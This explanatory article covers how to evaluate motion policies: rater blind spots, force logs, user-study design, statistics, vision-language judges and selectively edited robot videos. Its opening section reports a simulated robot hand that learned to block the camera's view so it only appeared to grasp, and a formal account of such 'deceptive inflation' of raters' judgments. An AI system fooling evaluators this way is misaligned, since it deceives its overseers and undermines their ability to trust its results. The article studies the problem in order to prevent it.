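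Some faults don't show from one camera position but would be obvious from another. The best-known example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better behavior. A program learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used the predictions as its reward in place of a written formula.

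In its post *Learning from Human Preferences*, OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training rewarded the robot for clips that raters preferred, whether or not it touched the object. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth.

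The trick works because a camera records every point along a line of sight at the same place in the image. Suppose an object is 2 metres from the camera and the hand is 1.8 metres away, directly in front of it. The hand covers the object in the image even though they are 20 centimetres apart. The only direct clue is that the hand looks 11% larger than it would beside the object, and a rater who has never seen this hand at a known distance can't use it. A camera at the side would show the gap, and the simulator would record zero contact force.

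Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed the general problem of raters who see only part of what happens. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs the average return that raters believe it earned. The two differ by the raters' errors:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the return, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it, counting overestimates as zero. Training on the raters' judgments maximizes J_obs. If the resulting policy has a lower true return than the best possible policy, it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than that policy, because otherwise its J_obs would be lower too.

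Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points. One policy achieves it in 70% of rollouts, and the raters judge every rollout correctly, so J and J_obs are both 7. Another policy never grasps anything, but the raters mistakenly see a grasp in 90% of its rollouts. Its J is 0, but its E⁺ and J_obs are both 9, so training favors this second policy. They call the second case *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up some true return to make its good behavior easier to see. For example, a hand might grasp the object and then waste time turning it towards the camera.

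A learning algorithm that knows exactly what the raters could and couldn't see can sometimes correct for a blind spot, because the raters' choices still determine the true return up to a constant. In other realistic cases, different returns would lead to the same choices, and collecting more ratings, even from more raters, cannot distinguish them. An extra camera or a contact sensor could help because it changes what the raters see.

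### Human choices and the simulator's corrections

If viewers can't see forces, their preferences should be only loosely related to whether a simulated body can perform a motion. The PP-Motion data allow a rough test of this. Zhao and colleagues took the motions and human choices from MotionPercept, which has 17,521 groups of four motions from one generator and 201 from another. They gave each motion a physical label, the error that remained when a simulated controller tried to follow it.

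To keep that error small, they first trained the controller on the whole collection and then trained it further on each motion. On the smaller set, the extra training reduced the average position error from 69 to 54 millimetres. So 15 of the original 69 millimetres came from the controller rather than the motion, and some of the remaining 54 may have too.

MotionCritic, the program trained only on human choices, had a correlation with the physical labels of 0.33 on the main set and 0.15 on the second, so it accounts for about 11% and 2% of their variation. Across twelve types of action, the correlation ranged from −0.28 to 0.69. It was negative for two of them, meaning that motions the program scored higher tended to be harder to perform. These figures somewhat understate the agreement between human choices and the physical labels, because MotionCritic predicts those choices imperfectly.

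Simple physical measures also predicted the human choices poorly. On the main set, where guessing would be right half the time, a measure of foot sliding picked the motion people preferred in 52% of pairs. Measures of feet sinking into the floor and of bodies floating above it did so in 51% and 55%. These results seem to contradict the footskate experiment by Pražák and colleagues, in which viewers always preferred the corrected clip, but the clips in that experiment differed only in the sliding. Two motions in MotionPercept can differ in everything. When one person waves convincingly and another waves like a puppet, a sliding foot probably doesn't determine which motion people prefer.

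Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that physical and human labels are well aligned because their program, trained on both, predicted human choices slightly better than MotionCritic did. The gain was 0.1 percentage points on the main set and 1.2 on the second. The second set has three pairs from each of the 201 groups, so its gain amounts to about seven pairs out of 603, which is weak support. Their examples also include a pair in which people chose a motion that floated and slid in the simulator over a more physically plausible one.

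### Keeping a log with the video

Someone who trains a policy in simulation does not need to estimate forces from the video, because the simulator already calculates them. The trainer only has to save them in a form that is easy to match to the video.

The log needs one row for every physics step, with the step number and the simulated time, because a log saved only once per frame would miss the same short impacts that the video misses. The recorder should also save the number of the physics step shown in each video frame. With 2-millisecond steps and 30 frames a second, frame 60 shows step 1,000, two seconds into the rollout. If the log has a spike at step 1,530, the trainer can go to frames 91 and 92 and see what the body was doing.

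The first thing to save is the contact force on each foot and on any other part that touches the ground. These forces also provide a check on the log. If the body ends a stretch of walking at the same height and vertical speed as it started, the total vertical force over that stretch must average to its weight. If a 70-kilogram body averages 600 newtons instead of 687, some of the upward force on it is missing from the log.

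The trainer can also check the height of the lowest point of each sole and the horizontal speed of the foot. A negative height means the foot has sunk into the floor. The speed matters only while the foot is planted, which the trainer can define as any time the contact force is above a small value such as 20 newtons. Multiplying the speed by the length of each time step and adding up the results over one period of contact gives the distance the foot slipped during that footstep.

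For each joint, the log should contain its velocity and the torque the simulator applied to it, which may be lower than the torque the controller commanded. Multiplying velocity by applied torque gives the mechanical power. The trainer should add up positive and negative power separately across joints. Otherwise a knee that absorbs 500 watts would cancel out a hip that produces 500, although both motors are working hard. The log should also contain the change in each command from one control step to the next.

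The trainer should write down force and torque limits before looking at the results. For human bodies, *PhyMotion* penalizes vertical forces above three times body weight and torques above 200 N·m at the ankle, 300 at the knee, 400 at the hip and 200 at the spine. For a robot, the motor's data sheet is a better source for these limits.

### A clean-looking clip that fails the log

Suppose a simulated 70-kilogram humanoid robot walks 10 metres in 8 seconds, taking 16 steps. It stays upright, its arms swing, and its feet don't seem to slip or leave the ground together. A viewer has watched the clip at normal speed and at quarter speed and found nothing wrong. The physics step is 2 milliseconds and the control step is 20. These could be the results from the log, with limits that the trainer chose beforehand:

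| Quantity | Logged value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vertical force | 687 N | Equal to body weight, 687 N | Pass |
| Peak vertical force on one foot | 3,400 N for 6 ms at each footfall | 2,060 N (three times body weight) | Fail |
| Deepest point of a planted sole | 1 mm below the floor | 5 mm | Pass |
| Slip per step | 4 mm | 10 mm | Pass |
| Peak knee torque | 260 N·m for 10 ms at each footfall | 150 N·m (motor) | Fail |
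| Peak knee power | 1,300 W | 900 W (motor) | Fail |
| Largest change in elbow command | 0.2 rad per control step | 0.1 rad | Fail |

All the faults a viewer might have seen are within their limits, and the four failures are almost invisible. The impact at each footfall averages only 612 newtons over the time between two frames, which is less than the body's weight. The elbow command jumps back and forth 25 times a second, but with a soft joint spring of 20 N·m per radian and a forearm of human size, the forearm moves less than a tenth of a degree either way.

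The knee torque would be within *PhyMotion*'s limit of 300 N·m, but that limit is meant for people, and this robot's motor can deliver only half as much. Even with the right limit, an average would hide the problem. *PhyMotion* calculates its torque score by averaging the share of frames above the limit across joint types and subtracting the result from 1. Here a knee exceeds its limit in 5 physics steps at each of 16 footfalls, which is 80 of the 4,000 steps, or 2%. The ankle, hip and spine never exceed theirs, so the formula gives a near-perfect score of 1 − 0.02/4 = 0.995 for this log. The peak torque and the number of violations are more informative.

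The robot might still walk without the extra torque, since the policy may be using it only because it is available. To find out, the trainer can cap the simulated knee motors at 150 N·m and 900 watts and rerun the policy from the same starting states. If it still walks, the torque spikes were unnecessary and a penalty in the reward may remove them. If it falls, the walk in the video depended on motors that the robot doesn't have, and the policy needs more training with the caps in place. The trainer can put a policy that passes through further tests, such as pushes and rougher ground.

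## Asking raters: user studies of how natural a motion looks

Researchers can check a log to see whether a knee exceeded its torque limit, but to measure how natural a walk looks, they have to ask viewers. In a typical user study, people watch two clips without knowing which method produced each and pick the one that looks more natural. Hundreds of answers may concern only a few clips, so the results can look more conclusive than they are.

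### The Puppeteer study

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) introduces Puppeteer, a method for training a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. Puppeteer's lower level learned to follow 836 recordings of human movement. Its upper level learns each new task and sends the lower level target positions for the head, hands and feet. The researchers compared Puppeteer with TD-MPC2, the learning algorithm they built both levels on. This baseline controlled the joints directly and was not trained on the recordings.

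The user study covered five tasks: running along a corridor, jumping over hurdles, avoiding walls, jumping over gaps and climbing stairs. The reward was proportional to forward speed in all five. The two methods earned similar returns on every task except the stairs.

The raters were 46 undergraduate and graduate students from several universities. Each watched ten pairs of clips, two pairs per task. Each clip lasted about ten seconds, and the two in a pair appeared side by side in random order. Raters were asked which one looked "more like the behavior of a real human" and could also answer that the two were equally natural.

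| Task | Baseline more natural | Equally natural | Puppeteer more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| Hurdles | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Walls | 1 | 2 | 89 |
| Gaps | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Stairs | 1 | 5 | 86 |
| Total | 2 (0.4%) | 9 (2.0%) | 449 (97.6%) |

These counts come from the paper's appendix. The 0% reported for the baseline in the main text matches them after rounding, but the 4% reported for "equally natural" is twice the share in the appendix. The mismatch is too small to affect the conclusion.

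The baseline earned the higher return on the stairs because it moved faster, by rolling up them. The rules ended an episode when any part of the body except a foot touched the floor, but evidently this didn't prevent rolling. The preference for Puppeteer was weaker on the stairs than on the other four tasks, although the main text describes it as especially pronounced there. Raters did not prefer Puppeteer in 6 of 92 answers on the stairs, compared with 5 of 368 on the other tasks. Even so, only one answer rated the rolling body as more natural.

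This lopsided result is less surprising given that Puppeteer had hundreds of recordings of people to copy, while nothing in the baseline's reward favored moving like a person.

### Wording the question

Raters should be asked about naturalness separately from other qualities, because a single question about which clip is "better" can hide differences between them. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (Izadpanah, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating human movement from a written description. One used an AI video generator and then recovered the three-dimensional movement from the video. The other used Kimodo, a program trained directly on recorded motion. Participants compared the results in pairs. In the first experiment, they chose the video-based motion 88% of the time when asked which better matched the description, 72% when asked which looked more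 like a real person moving, and 63% when asked which had fewer visible errors.

*Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), which generates videos of four-legged robots, combined naturalness and physical plausibility in one scale. Raters scored naturalness from 1 ("severely violates physics") to 10 ("completely natural"), so readers can't tell whether a low score means a stiff gait or a floating body.

A list of faults helps raters notice small problems, but it also steers them, which gives an advantage to a policy whose typical fault isn't on the list. In *Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), volunteers compared simulated people who walked to a table, grasped an object and carried it away. The researchers told them to look for shuffling, sliding, near-losses of balance and exaggerated movements. When the researchers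 later compared versions of their own method, they asked one group of volunteers which faults they noticed in sample motions. A second group then ranked the versions using the faults the first group mentioned most often. This gives the researchers less influence over the list.

### Choosing and matching the clips

A program should draw the clips at random from a fixed set of rollouts. *R2S-Eval* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies from video, pairs clips with the same task and starting configuration, and gives every task the same number of comparisons. Without that matching, one policy could win because its clips happened to have easier starting configurations.

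Researchers also have to decide whether to keep clips of failed rollouts. If they keep clips in which the body falls, some raters will mark the policy down for falling, so the ratings will reflect competence as well as naturalness. If they remove those clips, the result applies only to successful rollouts, and readers need to know how many were removed, because a policy that walks naturally in only one of ten attempts could still win every comparison.

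Both clips in a pair should be the same length, because a shorter one may reveal that an episode ended early. The camera and the body should match too. Izadpanah and colleagues put every motion on the same grey figure, on a flat floor with fixed lighting. For the automatic judge in their study, they also chose one fixed camera position per description that suited all the motions generated from it.

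Hiding the names of the methods isn't enough if raters can learn to recognize the methods. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, each of 20 groups contained three videos labelled A, B and C, and the description indicates that each letter stood for the same method throughout. A rater who liked C in the first few groups might start to expect C to be good. In *LYRIC*, which tested simulated characters that follow written instructions to carry objects, Han, Meng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by reassigning the letters at random in every trial.

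### Forced choice or rating scale

In a forced-choice comparison, the rater has to pick one of the clips. This is usually easier than giving a score, and it doesn't matter if one rater is stricter than another. But the results don't show how large the difference is or whether either clip looks good. For example, a policy that drags one leg can win 95% of comparisons against a policy that drags both.

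A rating scale can show that both clips look poor, if raters understand the scale in roughly the same way. In *Do We Measure What We Perceive?*, Justice, Adkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how similar two hand animations were on a scale from 1 to 7. Before the test, the researchers showed participants examples of very similar and very dissimilar motions, so that everyone had seen the full range.

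Comparisons among more than two methods need extra care, because similar methods can split the votes. Han and colleagues asked raters to choose the most natural of four clips. Their final controller received 73.3% of the votes and an earlier version of it received 25.2%. That doesn't mean that the earlier version would lose to an outside rival, because the two rivals received only 1.5% between them. *R2S-Eval* uses pairs instead and combines them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy i a strength sᵢ:

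probability that raters prefer policy i to policy j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If the same kind of model held for the four-way votes, the final controller would beat the earlier version in about 74% of direct comparisons (73.3 / 98.5). The model assumes that one number per policy is enough to predict viewers' choices, so it fails if, say, viewers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Allowing ties avoids forcing raters to guess, but how researchers count ties can change the reported result. In *ROOT*, raters could answer that they saw no clear distinction, and the reported preference is W / (W + L), where W is the number of wins and L the number of losses. If a method wins 20 comparisons, loses 5 and ties 75, the formula gives 80%, although raters preferred the method in only a fifth of the comparisons. Han and colleagues also offered "Neither/None", but the shares for the two controllers in their first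 test add up to 100%. The reported 64.7% isn't a possible share of the 140 trials, so they apparently left out trials where raters chose neither. Reporting the numbers of wins, losses and ties, as the Puppeteer study did, avoids this problem.

### Recruiting raters and fixing the analysis

Raters should not have worked on either method, and they should resemble the people the claim is about. Students suit a claim about ordinary viewers, but an animation studio might care more about animators. Online recruitment reaches a wider range of people, but some of them click without looking. Justice and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and included pairs in which neither animation had been altered. A rater who called such a pair very dissimilar probably wasn't paying attention. Han and colleagues also used attention checks and excluded the check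 trials from the results.

Before collecting answers, researchers should write down the main question, the rule for excluding raters, the treatment of ties and the statistical test. Otherwise they can try several reasonable analyses and report the most favorable one. Even in the Puppeteer study, the preference is 97.6% with ties included and 99.6% without them. When the results are close, a choice like that can decide which method appears to win.

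### How the published studies compare

*ROAM* (Zhang, Dabral and colleagues, 2023) tested animated characters that walk to a chair or sofa and sit down. Fifty people each made 12 comparisons between the new method and one of three earlier ones, and had to choose a winner each time. They answered one question about naturalness and one about how well the sitting motion fitted the chair. There were 600 comparisons in total, 200 for each earlier method. People preferred the new method to all three.

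Li and colleagues recruited 100 volunteers to compare pairs of policies on several aspects of the movement. For each policy, they randomly chose four sets of scene settings and recorded each rollout from three viewpoints, which makes it harder for a leg or an object to hide a fault. The published percentages rise in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, as they would if 100 people answered four questions each, but those 400 answers are based on four scenes per policy.

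| Study | Raters | Possible answers | Material | How the researchers chose the clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer study | 46 | Left, right, equal | 10 pairs | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 | Best clip, no ties | 12 comparisons per person | Randomly generated |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | Better policy on each aspect | 4 scenes per policy | Random scene settings |
| Han and colleagues | 14 | One of two or four clips, or neither | 29 scored trials per person | Not reported |
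| Izadpanah and colleagues | 43 | Left, right, same, cannot judge | 26 pairs per person | Not reported |

Only two of the five studies report a random element in the choice of clips. The other three controlled many sources of bias but left out clip selection, which could matter most. A researcher who picks the most striking examples can get an overwhelming preference even from honest raters who know nothing about the methods. Izadpanah and colleagues had 186 written descriptions across their three experiments, and they do not explain how they picked the pairs for human raters.

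### Why 460 answers may rest on ten clip pairs

Researchers often check a preference with a binomial test, which gives the probability (p) of a result at least as one-sided as the observed one if every answer were an independent coin toss. In the Puppeteer study, after removing the nine ties, 449 of the 451 answers favored the same method, so p is about 10⁻¹³⁰. But the answers aren't independent, because all 46 students watched the same ten pairs. If one clip of the baseline showed an awkward stumble, it would have influenced 46 answers at once.

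Counting larger units gives very different results:

| What counts as one independent result | Results in favor of Puppeteer | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, without ties | 449 of 451 | about 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| Rater | 46 of 46 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Clip pair | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |
| Task | 5 of 5 | 0.06 |
| Training seed, if there were three | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |

The row for raters can be worked out from the published counts. The 11 answers that did not favor Puppeteer came from only four of the ten pairs, so no student can have given more than four such answers. Every student therefore preferred Puppeteer in at least six pairs.

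Which row matters depends on the claim. For the claim that students prefer these particular clips, the relevant sample is the raters, and the evidence is overwhelming. For a claim about other rollouts of the same policies, it is the ten pairs. For the claim that the method tends to produce natural movement, it is the training runs, and the paper's main results use three seeds. Even three may overstate the number of independent samples, because Puppeteer's human-like style probably comes mainly from its lower level, and the researchers describe a single lower-level model that they reused for every task.

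The Puppeteer result is so consistent that the error hardly affects the conclusion about these policies. It matters more when two methods are close. Suppose 46 people judge ten pairs and everyone agrees on every pair, with method A winning six and method B four. A receives 276 of the 460 answers, or 60%. A binomial test on those answers gives p ≈ 0.00002, and the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. But A won only six of the ten pairs, and ten fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about three times in four.

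Zhang and colleagues applied a binomial test to the answers for each of three earlier methods and reported p < 0.001 for all three. Their description doesn't make clear whether all 50 participants saw the same 12 comparisons or a program generated new animations for each participant. If everyone saw the same comparisons, each test covers only four distinct ones, and even four wins out of four would give p = 0.125. If the animations were new for each participant, the test is much closer to valid.

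### Resampling raters, clips and seeds

A bootstrap can take the grouping into account, as long as it redraws whole groups instead of single answers. For a study in which every rater sees every pair, the steps are:

1. Make a table with one row per answer, showing the rater, the clip pair and the training seeds behind the two clips. Score the answer 1 for method A, 0 for method B and 0.5 for a tie.
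2. Draw training seeds at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do this separately for each method if their seeds aren't matched.
3. Within the drawn seeds, draw clip pairs with replacement.
4. Draw raters with replacement, and keep each drawn rater's answers to the drawn pairs. If a rater or a pair appears twice, its answers count twice.
5. Calculate the average score.
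6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

In the example with six wins and four losses, redrawing the pairs alone gives an interval from 30% to 90%. Treating the 460 answers as separate would give an interval of about 55% to 65%. With several tasks, the analyst can redraw the pairs within each task, which limits the conclusion to those tasks. Izadpanah and colleagues resampled the written descriptions 10,000 times for their automatic judge. Descriptions are the right unit to resample in a test with one judge and many descriptions.

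If every seed in the study produces a natural gait, a bootstrap gives far too narrow an interval, as it does when every rollout succeeds. The zero-failure formula gives a more realistic limit. If three out of three seeds are good, the method could still produce an unnatural gait in up to 63% of training runs (1 − 0.05^(1/3), at 95% confidence).

Raters' time is better spent on more clips. In the example, once the first rater had judged each pair, the other 45 added no information. The researchers could have collected the same 460 answers by showing 230 different pairs to two raters each, which would have cut the margin of error from about 30 percentage points to about 6. Those pairs should come from as many training seeds as the researchers can run.

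### Computed measures compared with people

User studies are slow, so researchers often use formulas instead. Justice and colleagues tested how well some common formulas match human judgment. They altered recorded hand movements by smoothing them, adding jitter, bending the finger joints by a constant angle or freezing the fingers. Then 62 people rated how much each altered animation differed from the original. The average difference in joint positions explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings, the difference in joint angles 3.0%, and the difference in angular velocity 15.2%.

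The result for positions is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers adjusted the alterations so that, at each level of intensity, every alteration moved the joints by the same average distance. The position formula therefore could not distinguish jitter from smoothing, although viewers could. This fairly demonstrates the formula's weakness, but the 6.4% might have been higher with a more ordinary mix of faults. The experiment also covered only hands. Rekik and colleagues found with whole-body animation that a formula fitted to human ratings can do much better, at least on the kinds of faults it was fitted to.

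Formulas can also give good scores to a body that does very little. In the first experiment by Izadpanah and colleagues, Kimodo's feet slid at 6.2 centimetres per second during contact with the ground, compared with 12.3 for the video-based motions, and its hands moved with about half as much jerk. Kimodo was clearly better by these measures, but people found the video-based motions more natural and saw fewer errors in them. Part of the explanation is that Kimodo often left actions out, and a figure that stands still cannot slide its feet. Kimodo completed 38% of the requested actions, compared with 86% for the video-based method.

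### Vision-language models as judges

Izadpanah and colleagues put their naturalness question to both people and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. This is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text as input, so it can answer the same questions as a human rater. The table shows the percentage of answers that favored the video-based method, neither method, and Kimodo, in that order.

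| Experiment | People | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods start from the same text | 72 / 15 / 13 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| Kimodo rebuilds a video-based motion from five poses | 75 / 14 / 11 | 11 / 84 / 5 |
| The video generator reworks a Kimodo motion, guided by five poses | 61 / 20 / 19 | 56 / 26 / 18 |

The judge's verdicts were fairly close to people's in the first and third experiments. In the second, it rated 84% of pairs as ties, while people had a clear preference. The two motions in each of those pairs were unusually similar because Kimodo's motion had to pass through five poses taken from the other. People evidently noticed differences in the movement between those poses that the judge did not detect.

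Some of the ties may instead come from inconsistent answers. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its two answers disagreed. A judge that always picked the first clip would therefore produce a tie every time. Random guessing would produce ties in only about half of the pairs, so it cannot explain a tie rate of 84%. The published figures don't separate pairs that the judge called equal from pairs on which it gave conflicting answers.

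The comparison is also imperfect because people and the judge saw different sets of clips. People evaluated 8 pairs in the second experiment and the judge evaluated 64. Still, the gap is large. The judge's wins minus its losses come to 6 percentage points (95% interval roughly −3 to 16), compared with 64 points for people.

Other tests of automatic judges have found better agreement with people, but mostly on the easier task of ranking whole systems. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, people and Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked three video generators in the same order on all three scales, and the paper concludes that the model is a reliable proxy for human perception. Three items have only six possible orders, so random scores would match the human order on any one scale one time in six. Li and colleagues compared five methods for reaching and grasping. GPT-4o's scores put the methods in the same order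 as the users' scores, except that the last two were swapped. Scores from another model, Kimi, swapped two neighboring pairs. *Open-UniMo* (2026) used 100 random examples per task and also found that people and an automatic judge agreed strongly on how to rank motion-generating models.

Ranking whole methods is easier than judging single clips, because a judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. A model can rank five methods correctly and still be unreliable for a trainer choosing the better-looking of two similar rollouts. A judge that works on simple movements may also struggle with complicated ones. *NextMotionQA* (2026) therefore compares judges with human experts at three levels: single actions, chains of actions, and movements that the text specifies by body part and time.

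Many judges see only a few still images from each clip. The two judge models in *TEXEDO* (2026), which generates humanoid robot motion from text, received 8 or 16 evenly spaced frames. In a ten-second clip, 16 frames are more than half a second apart, so a whole step can happen between two of them. Frames this far apart may be enough to check whether the robot waved as instructed, which was the models' task in that study, but not to judge jitter, sliding feet or a brief loss of contact.

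If a model's scores guide training, the final evaluation should use a different judge, because the policy may have learned movements that only the first model scores highly. *ROOT* used one model to observe rollouts during its search for a reward and three others to score the final behavior. It showed the three judges the robot from the left, the right and above, but not the name of the method or the reward code. The researchers interpreted the scores alongside measurements from the simulator, because a movement that looks plausible can have the wrong contact pattern. They also asked people to compare clips of three of the behaviors, including a crab-like crawl and a four-legged canter.

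Another approach is to give the judge more than video. *HumanTracker* (2026) describes HumanScore, which compares humanoid rollouts that follow the same recorded motion, using their poses, contacts, forces and velocities. Such a judge could detect the stiff landings and torque spikes that are hidden in a video, but it measures something closer to physical quality than to how natural the motion looks to viewers.

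### Preferred policies that fail more often

Li and colleagues found that raters can strongly prefer one policy over another that succeeds almost as often. In simple scenes, a baseline they adapted from an existing method grasped and lifted the object in 99.6% of episodes and carried it to the goal in 85.5%. Their main policy did only slightly better, at 99.8% and 88.8%. Yet volunteers chose the baseline in just 0.5% of answers about movement quality and in none of the answers about visible faults.

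Raters can also favor motion that often fails at its task. Li and colleagues trained another policy with real recordings of people reaching for objects. This policy carried the object to the goal in only 59.0% of episodes, but volunteers preferred it to the main policy in 55.2% of answers about visible faults. In a separate comparison with recent systems, WANDR scored highest for naturalness, 8.33 out of 10, but reached its target only 32% of the time. WANDR generates poses directly instead of controlling a body in a physics simulator, so it never has to keep its balance.

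Han and colleagues found a similar gap in naturalness between methods with equal success. On test tasks held back from training, an early version of their controller and a rival system each solved 74.2% of the tasks, but the early version received 25.2% of the votes for naturalness and the rival 1.1%. A task counted as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded, so the success rates overstate how reliably the controllers perform on a single attempt.

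Training for smooth movement can make a policy worse at its task. When Han and colleagues removed the reward for completing the task, the movement had less jerk (226 against 257 metres per second cubed) and matched the written instructions better, but the share of tasks solved fell from 90.3% to 74.9%. Reaching again for a slipping object or correcting its final position makes a movement less smooth, so a policy that never attempts those corrections can look better in a clip.

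The rolling body on the stairs is harder to classify. It climbed faster, so it was better by the reward's definition of the task, but it was worse if the researchers wanted the humanoid to walk. The raters' answers can't show which definition is right. They also don't show how often either policy fell, since each student saw only two ten-second pairs from the stairs.

Researchers can measure naturalness and task success from the same set of rollouts. They might run each policy 200 times from matched starting states, record every success and failure, and draw the clips for raters at random from those 200. If they show raters only successful rollouts, they can report the preference among successes next to the success rate. For example, raters might prefer policy A in 80% of comparisons between successful rollouts, even though A succeeds in 60% of attempts and B in 95%.

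## Published clips: selection, editing and missing failures

Papers and company videos usually show clips that somebody chose because they looked good, whereas raters in a careful user study see a random sample from a known set of rollouts. The number of good clips available depends on the number of attempts as well as on the policy, and viewers rarely learn how many attempts were made.

### How a weak policy produces good clips

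If a policy succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time therefore yields at least one good take in ten attempts with a probability of 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The chance of at least three good takes is what remains after subtracting the chances of none, one and two:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

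For the same policy and 20 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.0008 − 0.0068 − 0.0278, or 96.5%.

The benchmark *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested seven policies on inexpensive robot arms. One of them, π0.5, had to put a candle into a lantern and close the door, and it succeeded in 9 of 30 rollouts (30%). A video of any three of those successes would show no failures, but three rollouts drawn at random from the 30 would all be successes only about 2% of the time.

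Even a policy that fails 99% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one good take in 299 attempts. A simulator can run that many quickly and unattended, though nobody would do so by hand for one clip.

Editing further improves the odds of showing a success. Suppose a task has five steps and the policy completes each one 60% of the time. It completes all five in only 8% of attempts (0.6⁵). But if an editor has footage of five separate attempts at each step, the chance of having at least one success for every step is 95%. The editor can then join those shots into what looks like one complete success, even if the policy never completed the whole task.

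### Choosing the best of several training seeds

The same formula applies to training runs. If a method produces a good gait in one run out of five on average, the probability of getting at least one good gait is 67% in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% in ten.

An honest count of attempts doesn't reveal selection among training runs. Suppose one run in five succeeds in 90% of its rollouts and the other four succeed in 10%. A trainer who films only the good run has a 73% chance of three successes in three attempts, and could then truthfully write "3 of 3" under the video. Someone else who trains the method once would get a success rate of 26% on average (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1).

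Picking the best run also inflates its measured success rate, just as picking the best-looking checkpoint does. If five policies each succeed half the time and the trainer tests each one ten times, the highest-scoring one will succeed in 6.8 of its ten tests on average.

Researchers can disclose how they select results. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) reports the average of the ten best of 80 to 90 evaluations run during training. It gives the formula and averages over all three training seeds instead of picking one. In the larger of its two test scenarios, each evaluation covered 612 trials. If the true success rate had stayed at 50% throughout, picking the ten best evaluations would have added about 3 percentage points by chance, compared with about 25 if each evaluation had covered only ten trials.

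### Three flawless clips and an unknown attempt count

The table shows what three good clips imply about the success rate for different numbers of attempts. The last column gives the lowest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence if the viewer knows only that at least three attempts worked.

| Attempts behind the three clips | Chance that a 10% policy yields three good takes | Chance that a 30% policy does | Lowest plausible success rate |
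|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 37% |
| 10 | 7% | 62% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 32% | 96.5% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 0.8% |

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a policy succeeds 90% or 30% of the time. If the team made three attempts and showed them all, three successes are 27 times as likely with a 90% policy as with a 30% policy (0.729 / 0.027). If the team made 20 attempts and showed only three successes, the ratio falls to 1.04, because either policy would almost always succeed at least three times. The viewer can then learn almost nothing from the clips about which success rate is correct.

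Three flawless clips, if genuine and uncut, show that the policy succeeded three times. If the number of attempts is unknown, they set no useful lower limit on its success rate. Hardware clips deserve slightly more trust than simulated ones, because having to reset a real robot makes hundreds of attempts less likely. But at one minute per attempt, a team can make 100 attempts in less than two hours.

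Cherry-picking is much harder with a long uncut recording than with a short clip. The research group Epoch AI notes that most robot demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips. One exception it describes is an hour of continuous video in which a humanoid from the company Figure sorts packages with about 95% accuracy. If a robot handled 200 packages in such an hour with a true success rate of 70%, it would average 140 successes, and even the best of 100 recorded hours would almost certainly fall far short of the 190 needed for 95% accuracy. However, the video doesn't show how the robot would do with other packages or in another building.

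### A checklist for published clips

Rules for honest robot videos go back at least to 2012, when the robotics blog Hizook proposed on-screen labels for speed, remote operation, outside cameras and tethers. In *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020), Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris asked researchers to record all trials, make edits clear, display the playback speed and point out supporting systems. The table adds two checks to their advice, one on the surroundings and one on the moment the clip ends.

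| What to check | What it could hide | Clues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt count | A low success rate | A count such as "38 of 50"; a recording of all trials |
| Cuts | Failed steps, repairs and long pauses | A new camera angle; objects that change place between shots |
| Playback speed | A slow robot | A speed label; people in the background; falling objects |
| Remote operation | A person making the decisions | An "autonomous" label, and any moment when it disappears |
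| Outside tracking cameras | A robot that can't locate itself or its objects | Reflective markers; printed tags; cameras around the room |
| Prepared surroundings | A policy that works only in this room with these objects | Special handles; marks on the table; the same room in every clip |
| Moment of ending | A fall or a dropped object just afterwards | A clip that stops at the instant of success |

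Rosen and colleagues took their bad examples from their own and their collaborators' work. In one video, a robot bakes cookies in a series of shots from different angles. Viewers can't tell how much the editors cut, for example from the stirring, or whether the shots come from one trial or several. In another, a person uses virtual reality to make a distant robot stack cups. The successful attempt is one continuous shot, but the video doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

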